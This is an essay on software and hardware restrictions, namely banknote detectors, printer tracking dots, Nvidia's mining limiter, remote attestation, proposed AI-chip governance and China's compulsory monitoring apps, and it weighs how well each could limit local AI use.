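By examining the program as it ran, Murdoch and Laurie (2004), in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, worked out some of the steps:

1. The software splits the picture into segments, sharpens them and describes each one as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions.
2. It compares each value with the average of its neighbours, which makes unusual values easier to find.
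3. It converts between log-polar and ordinary coordinates.
4. It extracts two lists of numbers and compares them with fixed limits, 7.0 and 1.9.

Log-polar coordinates give each wave's direction, θ, and the logarithm of its frequency, f. Watermark detectors often use them because turning a picture by an angle φ and enlarging it by a factor s merely shifts every point by the same amount:

(log f, θ) → (log f − log s, θ + φ)

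The pattern keeps its shape, so software can look for it without knowing the picture's size or angle. However, Murdoch found that fairly small distortions could prevent recognition.

Murdoch also timed the software. It quickly refused intact banknotes and opened ordinary pictures, but took a few extra seconds over borderline cases. He inferred that it runs a series of tests, starting with the fastest, and keeps a running score. After each test, the program refuses the picture if the score is above an upper limit, opens it if the score is below a lower limit, and otherwise runs the next test. A driver could check model weights in the same way, with little delay for most users.

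### How Adobe's customers found out

Adobe didn't mention the banknote check in Photoshop CS's instructions. According to CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*, the central bankers had asked the company not to, and it acknowledged the check only after a customer complained that the software behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 bill. Many customers protested about censorship.

Foster (2004), who worked at the Federal Reserve, told American officials in *Cat's out of the bag* that events were unfolding much as the central banks had anticipated. She was forwarding an email from Adobe's Kevin Connor, who wrote that the outcry had taken a little longer than he expected.

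In the same email, Connor acknowledged that the check also stopped people from scanning their own banknotes for lawful purposes. They would have to ask their central bank, or in the United States the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, for pictures that Photoshop could open. The columnist Bradner (2004) pointed out that even the US Secret Service could not have used Photoshop to make its own web page if the page had shown a current $20 bill instead of an old one.

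Pictures unrelated to money were less of a problem. Murdoch couldn't produce a false alarm, and he reports Adobe as saying that earlier versions of the software had raised too many to be acceptable. Most wrongly blocked users were therefore probably people copying real banknotes for lawful reasons, which the software couldn't detect.

Digimarc withheld the source code even from the companies that built the software into their products. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, asked what else the software might be doing, and Bradner wondered whether it had recorded his tests. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that it doesn't track how people use their devices and that independent tests found no effect on privacy. This is probably true, since owners can observe what their computers send, though they first had to find out that the software was there.

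Another security expert, Bruce Schneier, called it a great system that stopped casual counterfeiters without affecting privacy. A commenter discussing Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency* asked which other images companies might have to block. More than twenty years later, Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* still describes a check for banknotes only.

### Agreement instead of law

Companies adopted the software voluntarily. Besides Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro, Murdoch and Laurie list HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software. Microsoft told CBS News that it hadn't built the check into Windows. According to GCN (2004), the Federal Reserve offered the code for free but wouldn't say how many companies used it, citing confidentiality agreements.

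The arrangement has lasted. According to Digimarc's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company's contract with the central banks runs until the end of 2029 and provided 41% of its revenue in 2025. The CBCDG has grown from 27 members in 2004 to 36.

In 2004, the European Central Bank (ECB) was pressing for EU rules that would make manufacturers and importers include the system, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. Murdoch and Laurie quote a draft description that covered any hardware or software capable of capturing or manipulating digital images for counterfeiting. They asked whether it would apply to the image editor GIMP, the programming language Perl or even the core of the Linux operating system. The proposal doesn't seem to have become law.

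These programs are open source, so anyone can read and change their code, and a user could remove the check. EDRi quotes the journalist Declan McCullagh, who argued that the proposal relied on users being unable to modify their software and on the supplier being subject to European law, two conditions that open-source software tends not to meet.

Voluntary adoption also gave companies some control over quality. Adobe could refuse a version with too many false alarms, but a company legally required to adopt it might have to choose between annoying its customers and withdrawing its product.

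### Did counterfeiting fall?

Counterfeiting with home equipment had become a serious problem by the time the system appeared. Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada told CBS News that people made nearly all of Canada's counterfeit money with personal computers and inkjet printers. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) also reports a rise in small-scale counterfeiting.

The authorities removed about 307,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in the first half of 2004, according to The Irish Times. They removed about 554,000 in all of 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes, according to the ECB's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025). The 2024 total is slightly below the annual pace of early 2004, although far more euro notes are now in circulation.

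This is consistent with the restriction being useful, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed. Central banks also introduced notes that are harder to imitate and taught people how to check them. The E-Sylum's *Cyber Counterfeit Detector* (2004) quotes Wired magazine, which called the Photoshop check "little more than a speed bump" because users quickly found ways around it.

Professional counterfeiters still operate. *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025) supports the continued use of the system, but also mentions counterfeiting hotspots in Türkiye and China and high-quality counterfeits sold online. The software most likely discourages people who would print a few notes at home and does little against organised groups.

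### Printers that identify themselves

Copier and printer makers also built a tracing tool. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, too faint for most people to notice. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded the dots from one series of Xerox printers and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. If the manufacturer or seller knows who bought the printer, investigators can trace a counterfeit note to the buyer.

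The dots don't prevent counterfeiting. Murdoch and Laurie compare them to computer audit logs, which help investigators afterwards and may deter people who know about them. The dots work less well against someone who buys a cheap inkjet printer with cash.

Tracing also affects people who never copy money. The banknote check interferes only with pictures it recognises, but the dots go on every page, including an anonymous complaint or a political leaflet. The printer doesn't have to send anything over the internet, because whoever finds the page also has the information. A similar rule for local AI might require programs to put a hidden mark in every text or picture to identify the computer that produced it.

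Most owners didn't know about either system. The two systems show that manufacturers can build a restriction without tracing people, but can still add a tracing tool to the same machine.

### A limit on mining and bills on gun parts

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to restrict a type of calculation rather than a type of image. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by having computers perform huge numbers of calculations, were buying up its gaming cards, so it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Ethereum was then the most profitable coin to mine on such cards. The card's chip, built-in software and driver checked one another to prevent tampering.

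Within three weeks, Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that removed the limiter in some cases. From May it sold more gaming cards with an improved version. The improved limiter worked as intended for about three months, until August, when mining programs were back to about 70% of full speed. It worked partly for another nine months, until they reached full speed in May 2022. The limiter lost most of its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

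Nvidia had the advantage of controlling both the chip and the driver, and it had to recognise only one well-known calculation. It also didn't need to stop miners completely, because halving a card's speed could make mining unprofitable. But the profits from mining gave programmers a strong reason to defeat the limiter.

In early 2026, bills in Washington (HB 2321) and California (AB 2047) proposed requiring 3D printers to check designs and refuse to make gun parts. New York's governor included a similar requirement in her budget proposal.

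Such a check would be much harder to build than the one for banknotes. Central banks put a mark on banknotes, but gun parts have no such mark, so the printer would have to recognize them by shape. Some look like ordinary tubes or brackets, so the check might block someone who is repairing a bicycle. Many hobbyists also run their printers with open-source software that they can replace, which raises McCullagh's objection again.

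### How far the comparison with AI holds

The banknote check has three advantages: the pattern is fixed, the number of manufacturers is limited, and counterfeiting does most of its harm in large quantities. Checks on model weights or on training with consumer chips would have only some of these advantages.

| | Banknotes | Model weights | Training on consumer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern chosen by the issuer | Yes | Only if the developer adds one, and users can alter the weights | No, only a type of calculation |
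| Few manufacturers | Yes for copiers, less so for image software | Yes for graphics cards, no for programs that run models | Yes |
| Harm mainly in quantity | Yes | Yes for petty fraud, no for a pandemic | Mostly, since a dangerous training run needs many chips |

A central bank adds a pattern to its notes to prevent copying, but the developer of an open model publishes the weights for people to copy. A legislature could require developers to hide a mark in the weights first, but if it can regulate a developer before publication, it can also stop the release. The comparison works better for closed models, whose developers might add a mark so that graphics cards would refuse to run stolen copies. A skilled user could probably remove the mark by altering the weights.

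Few companies design graphics chips, so a government could fairly easily get them to add a check to new drivers, although skilled users could still get around it. Even a check in a few popular programs would stop some casual users, as Photoshop's banknote check does.

The most important difference is how much harm one missed attempt can do. If software prevents 90% of counterfeiting attempts, losses from counterfeit money fall by roughly 90%, and a shop or bank may still catch a note that the software missed. With a model that could help cause a pandemic, a single missed attempt may be enough to cause one. A block that misses as many attempts as the one on banknotes could therefore be inadequate against pandemics, even if it is worthwhile against fraud.

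A restriction that some people evade is more useful against secret training on consumer hardware, because the developer needs so many devices. Plan A estimates that such training would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If a limiter kept nine in ten devices from taking part, the developer would need 50–100% of the rest, which is hardly possible. But this protection would also weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take less than eight months to offset a limiter that only halved each device's speed, as Nvidia's did.

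Training is also harder to detect than mining, but Plan A's redesigned consumer chips wouldn't need to detect it if they exchanged data more slowly.

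## Remote attestation: proving to others what a computer runs

Nobody outside the computer can tell if a user removes the banknote check from an image program, and a block on AI models would have the same weakness. Remote attestation is meant to fix this by having a chip in the computer sign a statement of which software is running. Another party, such as a bank or a licensing office, checks the statement before giving the owner something they want.

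Supporters see attestation as a substitute for inspectors because the statement a computer sends can reveal very little. Critics have argued since 2003 that attestation takes control of a computer away from the person who bought it.

### How a computer proves what it started

Most recent PCs contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Intel's *TPM Event Logs* describes its 24 registers, small stores that hold one hash each. Programs can't write whatever they like into these registers. They can only add a measurement, which is a hash of the next piece of software:

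new value = hash(old value joined with measurement)

Hashing works in only one direction, so no program can later remove a measurement, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain.

The measuring has to start with something an attacker can't easily change. In *RFC 9334*, an internet standards body's description of attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a program in read-only memory. This program measures and then starts the bootloader, which chooses the operating system. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for a driver or an application.

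A toy hash shows what happens when someone alters one of these programs. It joins two three-digit numbers, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. The right-hand columns show the values after someone has altered the kernel.

| Step | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 000 | | 000 |
| 1. Bootloader | 412 | 000412 → 412 | 412 | 000412 → 412 |
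| 2. Kernel | 275 | 412275 → 514 | 903 | 412903 → 145 |
| 3. Graphics driver | 638 | 514638 → 186 | 638 | 145638 → 076 |

The driver is the same in both cases, but the final value is 076 instead of 186. An attacker could defeat the toy hash by replacing the driver with a program whose measurement is 748, which brings the register back to 186. A real hash such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and there is no known shortcut to finding the right one.

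The computer then has to prove the final value to somebody else:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
2. The security chip combines this number with the register's value and signs the result with a private key stored in the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones.

Without the random number, a computer could keep sending an old answer from before the change, as GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* points out.

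With 50 approved bootloaders, 100 kernels and 200 drivers, a list of approved final values would need a million entries, one for each combination. The computer can instead send a log of its measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation, checks that the result matches the signed value and looks up each program in a list of only 350 entries. But the log reveals much more about the computer than the final value does.

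Birkholz and colleagues limit who sees what a computer runs by separating the verifier from the "relying party", which receives only the verdict. A bank could learn that a customer's computer had passed without learning what was on it. The verifier would still learn what was on it, and could also recognise the computer if its chip used the same key every time.

Passing the check doesn't mean that the software is safe. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), an analysis for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says that the hash only distinguishes one program from another and doesn't show whether a program is good or bad. The measurements also normally cover programs rather than the data they work on, so an attestation might show that a computer had started a standard AI program, but not which model its owner had loaded.

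### Where attestation already runs

Many phone apps use remote attestation. The Android Developers Blog (2023) names two Google services, Play Integrity and Firebase App Check, that help an app's servers decide whether to trust a request. A bank can use such a service to refuse a phone whose owner has replaced the operating system. Several online games for Windows now require a security chip to make cheating harder.

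Copy protection was one of the original purposes of remote attestation. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the Cambridge security researcher Anderson (2003) gave the example of Disney selling *Snow White* online. Disney's server would send the encrypted film only to a computer that could prove it was running an approved player, and the computer's security chip would release the key only to that player. Streaming services now make similar checks before sending high-resolution films.

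In data centres, attestation can protect the customer from the company that owns the machine. With confidential computing, the processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the company's staff can't read, and the customer asks for an attestation before sending anything. Most of these systems still rely on a computer's main processor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests of several DeepSeek models in which graphics chips were on average 12 times faster than main processors. Nvidia has extended the protection to its graphics chips.

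A hosting company could use remote attestation to show that its software keeps no record of conversations. Under a policy like Plan A's zero data retention, customers would then have better evidence of compliance than the company's promise, and people who could no longer run a model at home would give up less privacy by using a hosted one.

### Google's proposal for the web

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a form of attestation for web browsers. A website would request proof that the browser was running on a genuine, unmodified device. The browser would contact an outside attester, which would check the device and return a signed token for the website.

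The engineers wanted to help websites detect fake users, such as programs that buy up concert tickets. In *Intent to Prototype* (2023), the discussion that followed their announcement, one of them argued that websites were already trying to do this with data that also let them track people, and that a signed token could replace that data. But a colleague, Rick Byers, saw "a fundamental tradeoff with no win-win solutions".

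Critics feared that websites would use the token to turn away people with ad blockers or modified systems. According to 9to5Google, they objected that the proposal would bring copy protection to the open web. Schoen had described this danger twenty years earlier. Microsoft's MSN site once briefly refused to serve other companies' browsers, and users got in by making their browsers pose as Microsoft's, a workaround that attestation would have made impossible.

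Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and archived the project. On the Android Developers Blog, it announced a much narrower trial, limited to media players embedded in Android apps. Public opposition had stopped attestation in browsers, but phone apps kept the checks they already had. Google could also abandon a voluntary feature more easily than a government could repeal a law.

### Caps and licences for AI chips

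Several proposals would use similar hardware to limit AI training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines these proposals into a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a threshold.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could cap computing power by stopping the chip when it reaches the limit.

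A developer could get around a cap on each chip by splitting the work among many chips. If each chip were limited to 10²² operations, a hundred of them could still do 10²⁴. FlexHEG would therefore give every intermediate result a signed receipt recording how much computation went into it. The receipt would stay with the result as it passed between chips, and adding up the receipts would give the total computation behind the finished weights across all chips.

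An offline licence is simpler. It gives a chip a budget of operations, and when the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down greatly until it receives a new licence. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use up 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. The new licence could arrive on a memory stick, so the method also works in a data centre with no internet connection. The authorities could refuse to renew the licence if somebody had moved the chip to a forbidden country. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the research organisation RAND proposed such licences mainly to support American export controls.

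| Mechanism | What it does | Time needed, as estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Enforces changeable rules inside a sealed box | Several years | Needs redesigned or refitted chips |
| Tamper-proof cap | Stops the chip at a set number of operations | Several years | Developers can split the work |
| Offline licence | Makes the chip wait for a new budget | Within a year, using chip firmware | Owners may tamper with the firmware or forge a licence |
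| Fixed set | Limits how many chips can work together, or how fast | Less than a year | Newer training methods need much less communication |
| Model locking | Encrypts new weights until an authority approves their use | 1–5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

The estimates that Al Ramiah and colleagues collected are probably optimistic. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable to speculative and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, including counting operations on the chip and built-in enforcement, were the least mature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concedes that some readers will find FlexHEG excessive, that others will think it would come too late, and that one of these groups may be right.

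Model locking could allow a limited kind of local use. RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that releases the key to an AI model only after the customer's device passes attestation. The model runs on that device, but even the customer can't read the weights. A developer could use this to offer a closed model for home computers, and the user's prompts could stay private. Model locking wouldn't help with open weights, which anyone can already read.

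### Why a cap wouldn't stop home use

These proposals, like Plan A's chip rules, are mostly for data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) focuses on AI accelerators, whose owners are companies that an authority can license and visit.

A cap on operations would do almost nothing to stop people from running models on a home computer. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 billion operations to generate a token. Suppose a gaming computer has a quarter of an H100's peak speed and averages 40% of that. In one hour it does enough operations to generate 6.6 million tokens, the length of about fifty novels. Games use somewhat different arithmetic, but any cap that allowed an hour of demanding games a day would also allow far more AI use than most people want.

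Some functions would reveal much more about a person on a private device than in a data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that securely report their location, so that officials can notice smuggling. A chip that tracks a company's equipment in a data centre would track the owner if it were in a laptop.

Licences would also create problems for people who had done nothing wrong. If a renewal were wrongly refused, the owner could lose some of the computer's functions. Each renewal would show the authorities that a particular computer was still in use, as a compulsory driver update would.

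### Attestation instead of a ban on open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants governments to control chips and leave model weights largely unrestricted. He argues that restricting open weights would push users towards unmonitored services and make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. He cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 had the graphics chips needed for AI. Institutions elsewhere can still download small open models and run them on ordinary servers.

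He proposes three initial rules for chips capable of attestation:

- They keep a signed record of training runs above a threshold.
- Models near the current frontier run only as registered copies, which nobody can duplicate without permission.
- The chips check in periodically, and a chip that misses its deadline loses some functions.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If a model can run only as a registered copy, people can't freely download, alter and run it. If the developer publishes readable weights anyway, people can run them on chips without the restriction. Gomes's proposal would therefore leave smaller models open but in effect close the most capable ones.

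The technology for registered copies is also at an early stage. Keyfort, one system he cites, can move a protected program with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data between machines in 0.7 seconds. A 13.5 GB model is over 800,000 times larger than that data limit.

Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, the first rule would miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. In an experiment Gomes cites, this took only ten examples and less than $0.20. To detect it, the chip would have to record even very small training runs, so the authorities would also learn about many harmless experiments.

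### Who decides what a computer may run

The privacy case for attestation is strongest in data centres. Rival countries are unlikely to let each other's inspectors examine their code and training data. FlexHEG could instead confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computation and reveal nothing else. Its design would be open, so each country could check it for hidden functions.

Anderson and Schoen worried more about who decides which software passes than about what attestation reveals. Schoen accepted that the technology doesn't inherently spy on anyone or prevent anyone from running a program, and that owners can switch it off. But if enough websites and companies demand an attestation, refusing to give one puts an owner at a serious disadvantage. Attestation also treats an owner's deliberate changes the same as changes made by a virus.

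Anderson expected governments to take advantage of this. He thought the police would begin with a court order against a picture of child abuse, and computers would delete the picture or report it. People would then get orders in libel and copyright cases, and eventually a dictator's secret police could erase everything a dissident had written. He thought that by 2008 people might find it intolerable to switch the system off.

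That hasn't happened on PCs. More than twenty years later, owners can still install Linux and run programs they wrote themselves without approval. Phones have come closer to his prediction, because people who modify them may lose access to some apps. So attestation doesn't have to lead to censorship, but PC owners have been protected partly because they can choose other software. A law that made attestation compulsory would remove that protection.

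Anderson also joked in Berlin that in 2010 a President Clinton might have a red button for turning off all the PCs in China. Offline licensing would deliberately create such a button for AI chips. Because of this danger, Gomes would require several parties to sign before anyone could slow or disable a chip. He also wants public logs of every such action, rules that expire unless renewed, and seats for civil society groups on the oversight body. These safeguards would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but they wouldn't help much if the participating governments agreed to the abuse.

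Schoen proposed a technical remedy called Owner Override. An owner sitting at the computer could tell the chip to sign a false statement about the computer's software. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen acknowledges that attestation could then no longer prevent cheating in online games.

Owner Override would defeat a limit on AI for the same reason. A government can't rely on a chip's signed statements if the owner can have it sign false ones. But without the override, somebody other than the owner has the final say over what the computer can attest. A government can reasonably deny the override to a company that runs a licensed data centre, since it wants to check that company. Denying it to everyone with a laptop would affect a vast number of people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

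### What it would take to bind local AI

Attestation works when a computer's owner wants something from another party, who can ask for a signed statement in return. A person who runs a model on a disconnected computer needs nothing from another party, so nobody has an opportunity to ask. Banks and internet providers could refuse to deal with unapproved computers, but the owner could use one computer for banking and another for AI. To control the one used for AI, regulators would need manufacturers to build chips that don't work without approval.

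The government would then have to stop the sale of unlocked machines, which let their owners install any software they like. Anderson describes a Microsoft talk whose speaker said that screening files for copyrighted material would work only if everyone used a trusted operating system. When Anderson asked whether that meant getting rid of Linux, the speaker replied that Linux users would have to be made to use the screening. A limit on local AI would need a similar rule that also covered imported and second-hand computers.

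Old hardware would remain a problem for years. Gomes argues that regulating new chips is enough, as it was when governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This is fairly convincing for data centres. If the total computing power of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales have grown recently, today's chips would provide only 1% of it after five years. But millions of them would still exist, and a pause that slowed the production of new chips would keep their share higher.

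People replace home computers more slowly. If they replaced a fifth of them each year, about a third of the old ones would still be in use after five years and 11% after ten, or over 100 million out of a billion. People who wanted to run a banned model would probably keep their old computers longest, and a machine that can run a model today will still be able to run it in ten years. The government would have to buy back or confiscate old computers to remove them from use faster.

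A limit enforced by attestation would also have to restrict general programming. An approved programming language can run whatever code the owner writes, including the fairly short program needed to run a model. The attestation would show that the computer had started the approved language, but not what code the owner then ran. Web browsers can run such code too. The authorities would therefore have to approve individual programs, or limit what people without a licence could write.

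Schoen called deciding which software is bad "a truly daunting task" and thought users were right to insist on writing programs without permission.

People with physical access to such hardware have broken its protections before. This may be tolerable in a data centre. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that for verification, the box around a chip only has to show when someone has tampered with it, so that nobody could secretly open a large number of them. Inspectors can check the seals on a few thousand chips in one building, but to check home computers, officials would have to visit the owners or make them bring the machines in.

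## Monitoring software required by the state in China

Human Rights Watch (2025) quotes a villager in Tibet who said in November 2021 that local leaders had made residents gather so that police could look through their phones. In other Tibetan areas, police and party members have visited homes to get people to install a police app. In 2009, the Chinese government tried a less direct approach, putting filtering software on every new PC.

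### Green Dam on new PCs

In June 2009 news broke that every PC sold in China from 1 July would have to come with a program called Green Dam Youth Escort. The stated aim was to protect children from harmful websites, according to OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*. Manufacturers had to either install the program or include it on a CD. A press release summarised by CircleID (2009) claimed that schools had already installed it on nearly 518,000 computers and that Lenovo and two other Chinese companies had agreed to include it.

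Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, found three filters:

- The image filter blocked online pictures with large areas of skin colour, unless they were close-ups of faces.
- The text filter read what people typed in various programs. If it found an obscenity or a politically sensitive phrase, such as a reference to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, it closed the program.
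- The web filter compared each address with a blacklist and recorded it.

Green Dam was therefore mainly an endpoint restriction, but it also kept a log. Wolchok and colleagues mention that it could optionally report banned content to the authorities, but do not describe how. Li, Chan and colleagues report in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* that some critics believed the software was designed to send users' keystrokes to remote servers.

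After less than 12 hours of testing, Wolchok and colleagues found that Green Dam also let any website take over a computer running it. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for each page's address. An address that was too long overwrote the neighbouring memory, where an attacker could place instructions.

The developers released a fix within days. It checked the length of the address and of each header (the extra information a browser sends), but not their total. If the memory held 1,000 characters, an address of 900 and a header of 900 would each pass but together overflow it. The researchers found this second flaw in just over an hour. They also found that updates to the blacklist arrived unencrypted, so an impostor could use them to install malicious software. Making the software compulsory would expose everyone who had to install it to these flaws.

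Green Dam was easy to avoid. According to Global Voices, Chinese users who tested it found that it ran only on Windows and did nothing in Firefox. Anyone with the administrator password could uninstall it, although some logs stayed on the disk. When a website explained how to reset the password, the developers added that site to the blacklist.

The government suddenly shelved the order. Li and colleagues link this to international media attention, while Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* blames bugs and widespread protests. American technology groups had urged China to reconsider, and the maker of CyberSitter, an American filter, accused Green Dam of copying its code. Nobody outside the government knows which factor mattered most. An analyst quoted in eWeek's *Chinese Green Dam Software Blocks Falun Gong and Other Content* thought that officials might worry about losing face,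 but that they could use the security holes as an excuse to postpone.

### A list of banned files in Xinjiang

In July 2017 a district of Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, told residents with Android phones to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, or "Net Guard", according to NTD, which cites Radio Free Asia. Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the region, said the authorities had forced them to install it.

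An audit for the Open Technology Fund, a programme with US government funding, examined versions of the app from that autumn. When someone opened the app, it worked through these steps:

1. It fetched new entries for its list of banned files.
2. It searched the phone's shared storage for 19 types of file, including music, videos, pictures and text.
3. It calculated an MD5 hash of each file (MD5 is an older method than SHA-256) and compared it with the list.
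4. It sent the phone's number and identifying codes to a server, along with the name, size and hash of any file that matched.
5. It asked the user to delete the matching files.

A phone with no banned files still sent its identifying codes, so the server could build a register of phones that had the app. In principle, the police could compare the register with phone companies' records to find people who hadn't installed it.

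The app sent all its data unencrypted. Someone on the same network could read the data, or add the details of a banned file to frame another person. The updates weren't signed either, so an attacker could replace the whole app.

Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed search results from a leaked police database. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, a city of 3.5 million people. The version that the Open Technology Fund examined showed its progress on the screen and ran only while it was open, although Human Rights Watch calls the searches surreptitious. If that version was typical, people opened the app an average of about nine times per phone.

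The police list had about 50,000 entries. The app found roughly 1,000 of those files, on about 1,400 phones.

| What the files contained | Share of the 1,000 matched files | Share of the 1,400 flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material, such as Quran readings | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome scenes | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political material | Not given | 6% |
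| Could not be identified | 28% | 48% |

The percentages of phones add up to more than 100% because one phone could hold several kinds of file. About 56 phones, or one in 21,000 of those searched, contained files known to call for violence. The real number may be higher, since nearly half the flagged phones had files that Human Rights Watch couldn't identify. But having such a file doesn't show that someone was planning an attack.

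Exact hashes almost never match the wrong file, so the software probably made very few mistakes. The injustice came from what the police had put on the list, which a more accurate scanner wouldn't have changed. The list included a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre and two episodes of a travel show that mentioned the war in Syria.

The penalties for such files could be severe. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old man who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed on to a friend. He was sentenced to six years in prison and his daughter to three. A leaked list from another part of Xinjiang names more than 2,000 people in a political education camp. About a tenth of them were there because they or a relative had downloaded or shared banned material. Neither account says that the app found the files.

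### A search at the border

Police at border crossings in Xinjiang put a different app, known as BXAQ or Fengcai, on travellers' phones and removed it after the search. The Berlin security company Cure53 examined the app for the Open Technology Fund in March 2019, and The New York Times analysed it that July.

Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "BXAQ"* (2019) reconstructs the procedure from the code. An officer takes the unlocked phone, installs the app and connects the phone to police Wi-Fi. The app has buttons to scan, upload and uninstall. It copies the owner's contacts, calendar, call records and text messages, lists the installed apps, and checks every file on the storage card against a list of banned hashes. It sends the results to a nearby police computer without a password or encryption. After the officer uninstalls the app, one small encrypted file with the date of the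 scan stays on the phone.

The list in this app had 73,314 hashes and included nearly all of the 50,000 that Human Rights Watch had seen in the older police list. The police had therefore added more than 21,000 files in about a year.

Cure53 considers the border app more intrusive than Jingwang Weishi, partly because it asked for more permissions and an officer enforced the installation. The border app was also much simpler to enforce, because the police had the phone in their hands and didn't need a register of installations or a way to stop people from deleting the app. But they learned only what was on the phone that day, and a traveller who knew about the search could bring an empty one.

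### The anti-fraud app

In March 2021 China's Ministry of Public Security and its computer emergency response team launched the National Anti-Fraud Centre app (Xue, 2021, *Anti-fraud app from Chinese police sees soaring downloads amid complaints*). It lets people report suspected scams to the police. Its purpose was easier to defend than that of the Xinjiang apps, and it spread nationwide.

The ministry only recommended the app. Many local agencies required it for their employees and for others they dealt with, such as students and tenants, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Slashdot's *China Uses Anti-fraud App To Track Access To Overseas Financial News Sites*. Party workers had to meet monthly installation quotas. In April 2021, visitors to the Shenzhen exhibition centre had to show security officers the app to enter, the South China Morning Post reported.

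Police also checked phones in the street. Chen describes a 20-year-old student in the city of Foshan who falsely told an officer that he had the app, then refused to show his screen. The police held him for two hours. By September 2021, the app was on more than 200 million phones, according to a Financial Times figure quoted in Global Times' *Popular Chinese anti-fraud app slammed by Western media* (2021). Global Times, a state newspaper, responded in that article that Chinese users had praised the app for identifying fraud quickly and accurately.

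Users have to scan their face and identity card before using the app. Quartz reported that some users complained that it requested 29 permissions, including live monitoring of calls and text messages. Its privacy terms bar disclosure of data without consent, except for national security.

Tibet Watch's *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), a technical study produced with the research network Turquoise Roof, links the app to databases run by the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau. According to Human Rights Watch, the study found the app could read private messages, call records and browsing history without the user's knowledge.

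An Open Technology Fund study of the iPhone version in 2022 was more limited, because most functions require a Chinese phone number. Extracts appear in a forum thread started by wkrp (2024), *“Anti-fraud” (反诈) spyware apps, phone inspections in China*. Unlike Jingwang Weishi, this app protected its communications well, which improves users' security but makes it harder for outsiders to see what it sends. The two studies are better evidence of what the app can collect than of what the police routinely look at.

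A few accounts suggest that the police used the app for more than preventing fraud. A man in Shanghai told the Financial Times that police had contacted him after he visited an American financial news site, and had asked whether he knew anyone abroad. He thought they were genuinely worried about foreign scams, but the questions made him feel that they didn't want him on foreign websites. He deleted the app afterwards.

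The app may not cause all such incidents. One participant in wkrp's thread said that while visiting China, he received a warning text and a recorded call from the anti-fraud hotline soon after opening a website, although he had not installed the app. If his account is right, the warnings came from monitoring on the phone network.

### What the software couldn't do alone

People found ways around all four programs, and how well each one worked depended mostly on what officials did about it.

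| Program | A way around it | What made that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Green Dam | Uninstall it or use another browser | Very little on home PCs |
| Jingwang Weishi | Alter the file or keep it on another device | Pressure from the police to install the app |
| Border app | Travel with an empty phone | An officer who searched the phone on the spot |
| Anti-fraud app | Install it only when somebody might check | Street checks, entry rules and installation quotas |

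The trade blog Commsrisk reports that Tibetans have used the method in the last row, for instance by installing the app before a long journey. Police force people to install it at checkpoints and compulsory meetings.

Even where the app is common, police still search phones by hand or with devices that extract their data. Human Rights Watch counted more than 60 reported cases since 2021 in which the authorities arrested Tibetans for political offences involving phones or the internet. In February 2024, police searched WeChat and TikTok accounts to find out who had posted about protests against a dam in Derge county. In October 2024, they searched monks' phones after news got out that the authorities had closed a monastery school.

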